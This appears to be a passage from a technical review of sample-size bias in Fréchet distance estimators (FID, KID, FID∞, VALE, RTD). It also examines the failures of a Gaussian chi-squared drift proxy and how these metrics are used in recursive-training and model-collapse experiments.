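| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| True FD | 1,123.0 | 1,114.8 |
| Average estimate, 50,000 samples | 1,133.7 | 1,136.2 |
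| Average estimate, 100,000 samples | 1,128.0 | 1,126.4 |

B is closer to the reference, but A scored better in all 100 trials at 50,000 samples. With 100,000 samples, B scored better in every trial. The bias in the estimated distance was about twice as large for B as for A at both sample sizes, and doubling the sample size roughly halved it for both.

Chen and colleagues describe this example as exactly Gaussian, but they overlook the step that removes negative values. The example is also extreme, since both distances are above 1,100 and differ by less than 1%. It proves that a standard sample size can give a consistently wrong ranking, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with real generators.

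### An unbiased alternative

No formula can remove the bias for every distribution. Bińkowski and colleagues prove this using a mixture that draws a fraction α of its samples from one Gaussian and the rest from another. For any estimator that uses n samples, the average result is a polynomial in α of degree at most n, because each sample contributes one factor of α or 1 − α. But FD contains the standard deviation of the mixture, which is the square root of a quadratic in α and in general is not a polynomial, so the average result cannot equal FD for every α. The proof relies on mixtures, so it leaves open whether an unbiased estimator exists for Gaussians alone. It also does not rule out estimators with a very small bias.

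Their alternative was the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which avoids the square root. It uses the same Inception features but compares them through a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors:

k(u, v) = (uᵀv/d + 1)³.

KID is the average similarity between two different generated images, plus the average between two different real images, minus twice the average between a generated image and a real one. Each average uses only pairs of independent images, so the KID estimate is unbiased at any sample size. It can be slightly negative when the two distributions match. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was essentially 0 with 2,000 images.

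Because the kernel is a cubic polynomial, KID compares means, covariances and third moments such as skewness, but no higher moments. The feature in the earlier example, which is always −1 or +1, has the same first three moments as a standard Gaussian, so neither KID nor FD would detect the difference. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, which is why Bińkowski and colleagues averaged KID over 100 subsets of 1,000 images.

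### Extrapolating to unlimited samples

KID is a different quantity from FID, so it cannot correct an FID score. Chong and Forsyth (2019) suspected that KID's relatively high variance had limited its use. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, they corrected FID itself, using a method that relies on the bias shrinking predictably.

Consider a single average I, such as the mean of one feature, and let G be the function that turns it into a score. With N samples, the measured average is I + ξ, where the error ξ has mean zero and variance C/N. A Taylor expansion gives

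G(I + ξ) ≈ G(I) + ξG′(I) + ½ξ²G″(I).

The second term averages to zero, but the third averages to ½G″(I)C/N. The same argument works for the many averages that enter FID, so

average FID with N samples ≈ true FID + K/N,

with further terms of order 1/N² and smaller. A plot of FID against 1/N should therefore be nearly a straight line, and the point where it meets 1/N = 0 estimates the FID for unlimited samples, which Chong and Forsyth call FID∞.

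The slope K depends on the generator. If the generated features have a standard deviation of s in every direction and the real features have a standard deviation of 1, the expansion by Chen and colleagues gives a bias of about ds²/n + s·d(d + 1)/(4n). The bias at s = 0.5 is about half the bias at s = 1. If a model loses diversity from one training round to the next, the bias therefore shrinks, and the plug-in score rises by less than the true FD, even if every round uses the same number of images.

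Chong and Forsyth showed that the ranking of models by FID can depend on sample size in practice. They trained two GANs with identical architectures and plotted the FID of each against 1/N. The lines crossed, so one GAN had the lower FID at some sample sizes and the other at the rest.

FID∞ was computed by generating a pool of 50,000 images, measuring FID on 15 subsets of between 5,000 and 50,000 images, and fitting a straight line. The result at infinity could not be checked, so the same lines were used to predict FID at 100,000 images. The predictions were close to the scores computed directly from 100,000 images, although this tests the line only over a doubling of the sample. Choosing the generator's noise inputs from an evenly spaced sequence instead of at random usually made the scores slightly less variable.

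Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, found the same bias in audio. The Fréchet distance between sets of audio features falls as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the music generator and the feature extractor. They note that papers introducing music generators typically do not disclose the sample size, which makes the published scores hard to compare.

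Gui and colleagues weakened their correction by drawing each subset with replacement, so the same piece of audio could appear several times. As a subset grows, its mean and covariance approach those of the pool, and the fitted line extrapolates to the pool's own plug-in score, which is still biased. Subsets must be drawn without replacement to correct for the finite pool. Chong and Forsyth also mention replacement in their text, but their published algorithm, as Chen and colleagues point out, shuffles the pool and takes the first N images, which is sampling without replacement.

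### How many samples an estimator needs

The straight line is an approximation, and nobody had proved how large its error could be for a given sample size until October 2026, when Chen and colleagues did so for Gaussian features and a reference whose mean and covariance are known exactly. They also assume that the variance is at most 1 in every direction and that the means are at most 1 apart, because without these limits rescaling the features would change the size of the error.

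The table below gives their results without constant factors. The last column shows how the required number of images grows with d for a fixed target error.

| Estimator | Error with n images | Growth in images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | √(d/n) + d²/n | d² |
| FID∞ | √(d/n) + d³/n² | d^(3/2) |
| VALE of order k | √(d/n) + d^(k+2)/n^(k+1) | d^((k+2)/(k+1)) |
| RTD | √(d/n) | d |
| Lower bound for any estimator | √(d/n) | d |

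The term √(d/n) is random error, and the second term is bias. Doubling the number of features requires about four times as many images for the plug-in estimator, 2.8 times as many for FID∞ and twice as many for RTD.

FID∞ cancels the 1/n part of the bias. In the simplest version, a researcher splits N images into groups of N/3 and 2N/3, doubles the larger group's score and subtracts the smaller group's score. If the true FD is 10 and the bias with all N images would be 2, the smaller group scores 16 on average and the larger group 13, so the estimate averages 2 × 13 − 16 = 10. The 1/n² part of the bias remains, and it grows as d³.

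VALE, short for variance-aware linear extrapolation, fits a polynomial in 1/n instead of a straight line. A polynomial of order 2 also cancels the 1/n² term, and higher orders cancel further terms. The fit gives more weight to larger subsets because their scores are less noisy. Higher orders amplify the noise, so Chen and colleagues compared only orders 1 to 3 in their final tests.

Relative Taylor debiasing (RTD) reduces the bias that comes from squaring noisy estimates. If a measurement equals x plus random noise, its square averages x² plus the variance of the noise, but the product of two independent measurements averages exactly x². RTD first uses some of the images to make a rough estimate of the covariance, then expands FD in powers of the remaining error. It estimates the second power with two separate batches of images, the third with three, and so on, so no batch's estimate is multiplied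 by itself. Stopping the expansion after a moderate number of terms leaves negligible bias.

No estimator can improve on RTD by more than a constant factor across all the Gaussians that the theorem covers. The proof uses two generators, one whose features have variance 1/2 in every direction and one whose features have variance 1/2 + 4ε/d. Their FDs from a reference with variance 1/8 differ by more than 2ε, so any estimator with an error below ε could be used to tell them apart. But the two distributions are so similar that no test can reliably distinguish them with fewer than d/(128ε²) samples. For 2,048 features and an error of 0.1, that means at least 1,600 images.

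The simpler estimators can fail badly in simulations. Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from a 5,000-dimensional Gaussian with a true FD of 5 and repeated this 50 times. The plug-in estimates averaged 37.9. FID∞ overcorrected, averaging −9.1, although a squared distance cannot be negative. Extrapolations of order 2 and 3, without VALE's weighting, averaged 6.9 and 4.8, and RTD averaged 4.9. The plug-in estimates were the furthest from the true value but had the smallest standard deviation, about 0.014.

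### The test on ImageNet generators

Chen and colleagues then tested the estimators on seven image generators trained on ImageNet, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, which build each image through a sequence of predictions. They extracted features with Inception-v3, DINOv2 (trained without class labels) and CLIP (trained to match images with captions). Each generator produced 550,000 images. They used the first 300,000 to compute a reference value for the generator's FD and split the other 250,000 into five test sets of 50,000.

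The table gives the typical error at 50,000 images, measured against RTD's estimate from 300,000 and averaged over the seven generators.

| Extractor | Number of features | Plug-in | FID∞ | VALE, order 2 | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 6.94 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| CLIP | 768 | 0.226 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.055 |

The rows are on different scales because the reference distances range from 0.33 to 1.96 for Inception-v3 and from 40 to 211 for DINOv2. For the generator with the smallest Inception distance, 0.33, a typical plug-in error is almost twice the distance. All the corrections remove most of this error, and they differ from one another by much less than they improve on the plug-in estimator.

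The bias was also similar across generators. The plug-in errors for Inception-v3 averaged 0.629, with a standard deviation of only 0.027. Most of the bias therefore cancels when we compare two of these generators at 50,000 images, and a wrong ranking is likely only if their true distances differ by a few hundredths. This is a milder problem than Chong and Forsyth suggest when they advise researchers never to compare generators at a finite sample size. But all seven generators are strong models of the same dataset, and a model that has drifted far from the real data may have a quite different bias.

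Chen and colleagues recommend RTD for 50,000 images and order-2 VALE for smaller samples. At 10,000 images with Inception features, order-2 VALE had an error of 0.137, about the same as FID∞ with 50,000 images. The plug-in error was 3.59 and RTD's was 101.6. They attribute RTD's failure to its rough first estimate of the covariance, which becomes unreliable when the number of images behind it is too close to the number of features. The test somewhat favored VALE, because they chose its settings using other images from the same seven generators.

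Nobody knows the true FD of these generators, so the errors are only as reliable as the reference values. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with references from FID∞ and the plug-in estimator. RTD was still the most accurate for Inception-v3, and order-2 VALE was still the most accurate for DINOv2. At 300,000 images, the FID∞ and RTD references for Inception-v3 differed by only 0.01 on average, whereas the plug-in reference differed from RTD's by 0.12. The close agreement between FID∞ and RTD is reassuring, but it would not reveal an error that they share.

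The theorems assume Gaussian features, which real extractors may not produce, so they do not guarantee these results. They also treat the real mean and covariance as known. This is reasonable when researchers compute them once from a large, fixed dataset, but not when the real sample is also small, as in the chi-squared proxy of Khelifa and colleagues, which uses 1,000 real images and has a different form of sampling error. Even a perfect estimate of FD would miss any difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged.

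## Sample size and regularisation in the chi-squared proxy

Sampling error usually inflates the Fréchet distance by a moderate amount that a researcher can estimate and subtract, but it can make the chi-squared proxy infinite. The divergence between the two fits is infinite once the generated variance reaches twice the real variance in any direction. With enough features, sampling error alone produces such a direction, even for a perfect generator.

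### How many images keep the divergence finite

Suppose the generator is perfect, so that the real and generated features have the same distribution in d dimensions and the true variance ratio is 1 in every direction. The measured ratios still scatter around 1. A direction is any weighted combination of features, so in some direction the generated sample will by chance vary much more than the real sample. The largest ratio over all directions is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_Q⁻¹Σ_P, called a Fisher matrix when both covariances are estimated from samples.

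Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, give the limit of this eigenvalue as the number of features and both sample sizes grow in proportion. Let c be the number of features divided by the number of generated images, and y the number of features divided by the number of real images, with y below 1. The largest ratio then approaches

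b = ((1 + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y))².

With M images in each set, c and y both equal d/M, and b is below 2 only if d/M is below 1 − 2√2/3, or about 0.057. A thousand images per set are enough for about 57 features, but a researcher needs about 9,000 per set for 512 features and about 36,000 for 2,048. If the real mean and covariance are known exactly, y is 0, b is (1 + √c)², and the limit on d/M rises to about 0.172. The researcher then needs about 3,000 generated images for 512 features and about 12,000 for 2,048.

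The true covariance does not matter here, because an invertible linear map of the features leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The features need not be Gaussian, but Wang and Yao assume that they are linear mixtures of independent variables. That may not hold for a classifier's features, so I would treat the thresholds as rough guides. They are also limits for large d and M, so in any one sample the largest ratio will fall somewhat above or below b.

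An estimated divergence can be finite and still be badly wrong. The table shows the values obtained by putting the full limiting distribution of the eigenvalues into the closed form for the chi-squared divergence, for a perfect generator and 1,000 images per set. The correct value in every row is 0. Including errors in the means would make the values slightly larger.

| Features | Largest variance ratio | χ² between the two fits |
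|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| 57 | 2.00 | about 190 |
| 512 | 14.7 | infinite |

Real drift increases the number of images needed. With 512 features, 10,000 images per set are enough for a perfect generator. But if the true generated variance is 1.6 times the real variance in one direction, the measured ratio settles near 2.01 by Wang and Yao's theorem, so the divergence between the fits is infinite even though the true divergence is 0.25. With only 1,000 images per set, sampling error alone puts the largest measured ratio at 14.7, and a true ratio of up to about 3.8 in a single direction leaves it unchanged.

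### Why the proxy is finite all the same

Khelifa and colleagues average over 1,000 real feature vectors, so their proxy is always finite. They also fit the reference Gaussian to the same vectors, so none of the vectors can lie very far out in its tails. If ε is zero, the vectors' squared distance from the mean, in units of the fitted covariance, averages d and never exceeds M − 1. The infinite part of the divergence comes from regions further out.

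When the same real feature vectors are used to fit the reference Gaussian q_f and to evaluate the density ratio, the average log ratio over them can never be positive. The log ratio of two Gaussian densities is a quadratic function of the feature vector, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance of the vectors. The real vectors have exactly the mean and covariance of q_f, so the average equals −KL(q_f‖p_f), where p_f is the Gaussian fitted to the generated features.

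The average log density ratio becomes very negative when there are many features. For example, with 512 Gaussian features, a perfect generator, 1,000 images per set and a negligible ε, the real vectors have an average squared distance of 512 from the Gaussian fitted to them, but about 1,050 from the Gaussian fitted to the generated vectors. Half the difference gives an average log ratio of about −270. Individual log ratios deviate from this average by about 50, which is far too little for any of the 1,000 to be close to zero. Every density ratio is therefore practically 0, every squared difference is practically 1, and the proxy comes out as 1.

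A generator that had drifted very far would also put almost no density on the real features and score 1, so in this regime the proxy doesn't distinguish a perfect generator from a terrible one. Khelifa and colleagues give no value for the number of features and say only that ε is small, so it is unclear how close their scores come to 1. An ε much larger than the variance in most of the low-variance directions would keep the proxy away from 1.

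Features with heavy tails cause the opposite error. Suppose the generated variance is 1.5 times the real variance in one direction, so the divergence between the fits is about 0.155. A real image six standard deviations from the mean in that direction has a density ratio of about 329, which adds about 108 to the average squared ratio over 1,000 images. A Gaussian would almost never produce such an image, but a real dataset might contain several.

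### Too few points for the average

Even if both Gaussians are exactly right and the evaluation points are independent draws from the reference, the average can have infinite variance. Its variance depends on the fourth power of the density ratio, which has a finite mean only if every variance ratio is below 4/3. For full covariance matrices, 4Σ_P⁻¹ − 3Σ_Q⁻¹ must be positive definite, which is the order-4 case of a condition that *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) quotes for Rényi divergences. Under the Fisher-matrix law, fits to a perfect generator meet this requirement only if d/M is below about 0.0103. That allows about 10 features with 1,000 images per set, while using 512 features would take about 50,000 images per set.

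The estimate may be far too low even when the estimator has finite variance. The earlier generator, whose variance is 10% too high in each of 2,048 directions, has a true divergence of about 29,500. Among 1,000 draws from the reference, the largest squared density ratio is typically about 26,000. That draw adds 26 to the average and the other 999 together add perhaps another 10, so the estimate is too low by a factor of several hundred.

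This problem is familiar from importance sampling, where a researcher draws from one distribution and weights the draws to compute averages under another. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, notes that rare, very large weights dominate second moments, and restates a theorem on how many draws are enough. The critical number is exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplies the draws. For the average squared density ratio, the target density is proportional to p²/q. For the generator above, the KL divergence is about 22, so the average needs around 4 billion draws. With the same 10% excess in 512 directions, the divergence is about 5.5 and the critical number about 250.

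The usual error bar can be small even when there are too few samples. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that if researchers stop once the estimated variance of their average is below a set tolerance, then with high probability they stop at or before a sample size that depends only on that tolerance, whatever the two distributions are. The paper points out that the variance estimate comes from the same draws as the average, so it misses the same rare, large weights.

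### What ε decides

The constant ε is added to make the covariance matrices safe to invert, but it also determines which directions affect the measures. Suppose that in one direction the generated features have a variance of 0.0003 and the real features 0.0001. The table shows what this direction contributes to each measure as larger values of ε are added to both variances.

| ε | Variance ratio | χ² between the fits | FD |
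|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | infinite | 0.000054 |
| 0.000001 | 2.98 | infinite | 0.000053 |
| 0.00011 | 1.95 | 2.3 | 0.000033 |
| 0.0002 | 1.67 | 0.34 | 0.000025 |
| 0.001 | 1.18 | 0.017 | 0.000008 |

Any of these values of ε could reasonably be called small. The divergence becomes finite once ε exceeds the generated variance minus twice the real variance, here 0.0001. Directions with variances far below ε have variance ratios near 1 and contribute almost nothing to the score, while directions with variances far above ε are unaffected. Changing ε also changes FD, but only in the fifth decimal place.

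The choice matters even more when there are fewer images than features. The reference covariance is invertible only if the real images outnumber the features. *CLT for large dimensional general Fisher matrices and its applications* (2014) has to assume this condition. With 2,048 features and 1,000 real images, the measured real variance is zero in at least 1,049 directions. In each of these directions, the ratio is (generated variance + ε)/ε, so it depends almost entirely on ε.

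Adding ε also removes one of the main attractions of a chi-squared divergence, its invariance to rescaling. With ε fixed at 0.001, doubling every feature raises the variances to 0.0012 and 0.0004, and the divergence rises from 0.017 to 0.22. Multiplying the features by ten instead makes the divergence infinite. Setting ε to a fixed fraction of the average real variance would restore invariance to uniform rescaling, but not to rescaling individual features.

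Regularising the divergence by adding ε to the diagonal of each covariance matrix is equivalent to adding independent Gaussian noise of variance ε to every feature in both sets. By the data-processing inequality, more noise cannot increase the divergence between the two Gaussians. But the proxy evaluates the noisy densities at the noiseless real features, so when ε is large, these points are too concentrated to represent the noisy reference distribution.

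### The offset in FID code

FID software often contains a similar constant, but it plays a much smaller role. JKU Linz's *fid score* (2018) first computes the matrix square root without an offset. It adds ε = 0.000001 to the diagonals of both covariance matrices and tries again only if the result contains infinite or undefined entries. The offset then affects only the cross term, not the separate traces of the two matrices. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, does the same. If the covariance matrices are identical and their variances are well above ε, the fallback lowers the score by 2dε for d features, or about 0.004 for 2,048 features.

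Among other implementations, the simet library always adds 0.000001 to the covariance matrices and raises the amount if the calculation fails. PyTorch's evaluation code avoids the matrix square root by summing the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ_PΣ_Q. Wu and Koelzer justify this shortcut theoretically in *Sorted eigenvalue comparison*. These choices could explain a discrepancy in the third decimal place of an FID, and they can determine whether a chi-squared score is finite.

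### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to measure the null value. A researcher splits the real images into disjoint sets of 1,000, treats one set in each pair as generated, and runs the recipe with the same extractor and the same ε. A training set of 50,000 images supplies 25 independent pairs. If the real-versus-real scores are about as high as the generator's, the proxy has not detected any difference between the generated and real images. Subtracting the null value is harder to defend, because sampling error multiplies 1 + χ² rather than adding to χ², and its size depends on the generator's covariance. Measuring the null value takes some computing time but no new images, so I see little excuse for leaving it out.

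Sweeping M and ε shows whether a conclusion depends on either. If a ranking of training rounds reverses between ε = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, it depends on the choice of ε. Generating more images takes sampling time, since Khelifa and colleagues use 1,000 denoising steps per image. But in their Fashion-MNIST protocol they already generate 45,000 images per round when 10% of the training data is fresh, and 25,000 when half of it is. Using more real images takes even less computation, because the extractor has to process them only once. Including all 50,000 real images in the reference fit reduces the number of generated images needed for a finite null value from 9,000 to about 3,400 with 512 features, and from 36,000 to about 23,000 with 2,048 features.

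Evaluating the ratio at held-out real images removes the artificial ceiling at 1, but this exposes the underlying problem without solving it. In the example with 512 features and 1,000 images per set, the log ratios at held-out points centre on 0 with a standard deviation of about 47. The largest of 1,000 is therefore around 150, and the proxy for a perfect generator exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. For computing the divergence between the two fits, the closed form is better than any set of points because it has no Monte Carlo error and makes an infinite result explicit.

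Covariance shrinkage reduces the error in the fits by replacing each measured covariance with a weighted average of itself and a simpler target, such as a diagonal matrix whose entries all equal the average variance. Suppose the 512 features truly have equal variances and no correlations. The known-reference limit puts the eigenvalues of each measured covariance between (1 − √(d/M))² and (1 + √(d/M))² times the true variance. A weight of about 74% on the target then guarantees that no ratio reaches 2. To give the same guarantee alone, ε would have to be about 2.8 times the true variance. Shrinkage also reduces real drift. A true ratio of 1.5 in one direction becomes about 1.13, and its contribution to χ² falls from 0.155 to 0.009. The weight also has to stay the same in every training round, because changing it could move the score by itself.

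Another option is to reduce the number of features by projecting both sets onto the directions in which the real features vary most. These principal components should be computed from a large real sample and kept fixed. A thousand images per set would support 10 or 20 of them with a modest null value. However, the proxy then misses any drift in the discarded directions, and a high-variance direction doesn't necessarily matter. FID users face a similar trade-off. For datasets with fewer than 2,048 images, Seitzer (2023), in *pytorch-fid 0.3.0*, offers shorter feature vectors from earlier Inception layers, but warns that the scores aren't comparable across lengths and may no longer correlate with visual quality.

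Reporting ln(1 + χ²) is easy, but infinite values remain infinite. KL divergence is finite whenever both covariances are invertible, but it still has a large null value. For 512 Gaussian features and a perfect generator, it is about 270 with 1,000 images per set, 14 with 10,000 and 2.7 with 50,000. Unlike the chi-squared null value, it declines smoothly as the sample grows, so a researcher can estimate it from real-versus-real splits and judge the drift against it. KL is less sensitive to the tails, which is a drawback for anyone worried about rare outputs, and the theory of recursive training that motivated the proxy applies to KL only when the drift is small. I still think KL is the better default for Gaussian fits.

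The last remedy replaces the Gaussians with a trained classifier that estimates the log density ratio r, and averages (e^r − 1)² over real features. For their ten-dimensional problem, Khelifa and colleagues used a three-layer network trained for 30 epochs on equal numbers of real and generated samples. Such a network can capture differences between distributions that a mean and covariance miss. But it needs retraining for every round, which adds variation, and with few images it can learn to separate the training samples almost perfectly even when the distributions match. The exponential also magnifies errors in r. Where the true ratio is large, overestimating r by 1 multiplies (e^r − 1)² by about 7.4.

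Theoretical guarantees for direct estimators tend not to cover the difficult cases. Rubenstein and colleagues list the assumptions behind several of them, including one that requires the density ratio to stay between two positive constants, and note that such assumptions may be hard to verify in practice. A researcher can enforce a bound by capping r, but the cap is a new constant that, like ε, limits how large the reported drift can be.

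## Recursive-training experiments: tracking drift from round to round

Recursive training, in which each new model learns partly or wholly from the previous one's output, can lead to model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes collapse to three errors that build up over rounds: a finite sample misses part of the distribution, the model may be unable to represent the rest, and training may not find the best available model.

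Drift builds up over the rounds, so these experiments are a natural test of a drift measure. The chi-squared proxy was designed for them, but the paper that defines it reports no values for it. Most of the published scores are Fréchet distances, which can rise for several different reasons.

### How fresh data reduces the divergence

In the set-up of Khelifa and colleagues, nothing marks which training images are real, so each new model learns the mixture of fresh data (a fraction α) and generated data. The (1 − α)² rule for such mixtures follows from one line of algebra. Let q be the density of the real data, p_i the density of the model after round i, and D_i the chi-squared divergence of that model from the real data. For the mixture, the density ratio minus one is

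(αq + (1 − α)p_i)/q − 1 = (1 − α)(p_i/q − 1).

Squaring this and averaging over the real data gives (1 − α)²D_i, so with 10% fresh data the divergence falls only to 81% of its old value. For KL divergence, the factor depends on the two distributions, but convexity guarantees that it is at most 1 − α.

Training on the mixture then adds new error. A diffusion model learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images. Let e_k be the squared error of the learned score in round k, summed along the path from pure noise to a finished image. When this error is small, the divergence between the new model and its training mixture is between about ηe_k/4 and about 4e_k. The factor η, which Khelifa and colleagues call the observability coefficient, is the share of the accumulated error's variance that can be recovered from the finished sample. Errors that cancel out along the path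 can't be detected in the sample, so η would be zero if all of them cancelled out.

Putting the two effects together suggests that the divergence after N rounds should behave like a discounted sum of past errors:

S_N = e_(N−1) + (1 − α)²e_(N−2) + (1 − α)⁴e_(N−3) + …

An error from ten rounds ago still has 12% of its original weight with 10% fresh data, but only about one millionth with 50% fresh data.

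The theorem says that D_N plus a constant equals this sum up to constant factors, provided that several conditions hold after some initial round:

- The score error in every round is small, and at least a fixed share of it shows in the finished samples.
- The errors of all future rounds add up to a finite total, so they must shrink towards zero.
- Rare sampling paths do not carry most of the error, and the model puts little probability where real data are extremely rare.

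The second condition is hard to meet. The error from a finite sample shrinks as the sample grows, so a developer who trains on the same number of images every round has no reason to expect the error to vanish.

The added constant also weakens the theorem, because in the proof it is at least as large as an upper bound on the divergence itself. The theorem's lower bound would therefore hold even if D_N were zero. The theorem limits how far the drift can grow, but it does not prove that the divergence follows the discounted sum.

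If the score error never falls below some level e, the divergence keeps returning to at least about αηe/(16(1 + (1 − α)²)). For η = 0.3, this lower bound is 0.001e with 10% fresh data (α = 0.1) and 0.017e with 90%. The bound rises with more fresh data, even though fresh data reduces drift, so the bound is probably far below the actual divergence when α is small.

### The (1 − α)² rule after a Gaussian fit

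A fixed feature extractor turns a mixture of images into a mixture of features with the same weights, so the (1 − α)² rule also holds exactly for the true feature distributions, but it fails when Gaussians are fitted to them. In the earlier example with excess variance, the Gaussian fits exaggerated the benefit of fresh data. When the mean has shifted, they can make fresh data look harmful.

Suppose a real feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the generated feature has the same variance but mean δ. If the training set is half fresh real data and half generated data, and the next model learns the mixture perfectly, its output has mean δ/2 and variance 1 + δ²/4. The extra variance comes from the difference between the two means.

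| Mean shift δ | χ² before mixing | True χ² after | χ² of the Gaussian fits after | FD before | FD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 | 2.12 | 3.4 | 2.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 13.4 | infinite | 4.00 | 1.17 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the fitted divergence is almost right. For a shift of two, the mixture's variance is exactly twice the real variance, so adding fresh data raises the fitted divergence from 53.6 to infinity, even though it cuts the true divergence by a factor of four. A researcher relying on the fits would conclude that the fresh data had made the model much worse.

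The fitted divergence is infinite once α(1 − α)δ² reaches 1. With 10% or 90% fresh data, this happens at a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations.

The Fréchet distance (FD) follows no exact rule, but in these examples it falls to between 26% and 29% of its old value, close to the 25% that chi-squared theory predicts. FD would describe the effect of fresh data better here than the fitted chi-squared divergence, even though the theory is about chi-squared divergence.

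### Twenty rounds in ten dimensions

Khelifa and colleagues first tested the theory on a ten-dimensional mixture of five Gaussian clusters, whose real density they knew. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.6 in every direction. They ran 20 rounds with 100,000 training points each, using fresh-data fractions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and repeated every setting ten times. They estimated the divergence with the trained classifier described earlier.

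The clusters gradually dispersed with 10% fresh data, spread visibly but kept their structure with 50%, and stayed stable with 90%. To see how long errors last, Khelifa and colleagues replaced the learned score in one round with a better one and measured how much the final divergence improved. With 10% fresh data, errors from more than ten rounds earlier still contributed significantly, whereas with 90% only errors from the latest round mattered. The replacement score came from a model trained on real data alone, so the replacement may also have removed drift inherited from earlier rounds.

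The measured divergence also followed the shape of the discounted sum. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the paper acknowledges, the upper curve in the comparison is a regression fitted to the measured divergences. Two adjustable parameters bring the predicted curve to the height of the measured values.

The absolute values are harder to interpret because the experiment estimates the score with a kernel density estimator instead of a neural network. The estimator places a Gaussian on every training point. Each Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.6, the same as the clusters, so each round of sampling adds a variance of about 0.36 in every direction. The clusters differ in only two coordinates. In the other eight, the real variance is 0.36, so a single round at least doubles it.

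With unlimited training points, this doubling would make the exact chi-squared divergence infinite from the first round on, whatever the fraction of fresh data. The classifier's estimates were finite because it was trained on finite samples. Its curves can still show which setting drifted more, but their height depends on the classifier and the sample size.

The same settings allow a comparison with Gaussian fits. The table gives the values that the eight coordinates approach over many rounds, calculated from the cloud width and the sampler's stopping time.

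| Fresh data | Generated variance ÷ real variance | χ² between Gaussian fits | FD over the eight coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 | infinite | 12.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | infinite | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.1 | infinite | 0.6 |

The Fréchet distance puts the three settings in the right order, while the chi-squared divergence between the fits cannot tell them apart.

### Images without a measured divergence

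Khelifa and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 real Fashion-MNIST images for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it for up to 100 epochs in each of ten rounds. The samples quickly lost sharpness and variety with 10% fresh data but kept both with 90%. They also ran experiments on CIFAR-10.

The paper defines the chi-squared proxy as its measure of divergence for both datasets but reports no values for it in the text or figures. It therefore provides no evidence that the proxy rises as an image model collapses, and it doesn't show whether sampling error would have kept the proxy near 1 throughout.

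Khelifa and colleagues argue that absolute divergences are too hard to estimate on images, so they rely on two other quantities instead. One is the memory structure, a chart of how much each past round contributes to the current divergence. On Fashion-MNIST, the chart shows contributions from all ten rounds with 10% fresh data, but only from the latest round with 90%. However, the caption gives the contributions as (1 − α)^(2(N−1−k)) times the score error of round k, which is the theory's formula. With 90% fresh data, this formula multiplies an error by 0.01 for every round that passes, so almost any set of errors would produce the same chart. The text describes the replacement procedure from the ten-dimensional experiment, which would be a real test of the theory, but the caption doesn't match that description.

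The score errors in the chart are also indirect. Nobody knows the true score for real images, so the experiment compares each round's network with the previous round's. A model that had collapsed completely and stopped changing would have an error of zero by this measure.

The other quantity, the observability coefficient, settled between about 0.25 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10 for all three fractions of fresh data, so roughly 30% of the error's variance is visible in the finished images. A value above zero supports the lower bound for a single round. But the coefficient is a ratio and does not measure how far the images have moved from the real ones. It was similar with 10% and 90% fresh data, even though the theory predicts very different amounts of accumulated drift.

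### Fréchet distances by round

Researchers used FID to track recursive training well before the chi-squared proxy existed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of training loop: one with only generated data, one that adds a fixed set of real images, and one that adds fresh real images each round. FID rose over five rounds in the loops with only generated data. Adding a fixed set of real images slowed the decline in quality and variety, and adding enough fresh real images each round prevented it.

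For these FID curves, Alemohammad and colleagues used the usual Inception features for faces but used LeNet, a small network designed for digit recognition, for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The two sets of scores have different scales, so a ten-point rise for digits does not represent the same amount of drift as a ten-point rise for faces.

In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a new diffusion model from scratch in each round. They trained it only on the previous model's output in some loops, and on a random selection from all the real and generated images so far in others. They also tested choosing training images that are far apart in DINOv2's feature space.

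The table lists scores that these studies and a 2026 follow-up, discussed below, state as numbers. All of them use FID.

| Experiment | Reference | Round | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, random selection | Real images | 8 | 75.7 |
| The same loop, spread-out selection | Real images | 8 | 44.7 |
| Shi and colleagues, digits, no guidance | Real images | 8 | 74.4 |
| Digits, with guidance | Real images | 8 | 66.2 |
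| Digits, with guidance and spread-out selection | Real images | 8 | 22.4 |
| Follow-up by Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, 10% fresh data | Predicted limit of collapse | 1 | about 33 |
| The same loop | Predicted limit of collapse | 8 | about 5 |

Shi and colleagues also report that spread-out selection improved FD-DINOv2. That check is not fully independent, because the selection method itself maximises distances between DINOv2 features.

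In the last two rows, a falling score is a sign of collapse. The follow-up paper studies an error that remains even if the network learns the score function perfectly. To keep the calculation stable, the sampler stops just before removing all the noise, so every image carries a little noise into the next training set. With a fixed stopping time and no other errors, the recursion converges to a unique limit, a mixture of real images with more and more noise added. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Khelifa and colleagues measured FID from this predicted limit, so the drop from 33 to 5 shows the model approaching the collapsed distribution.

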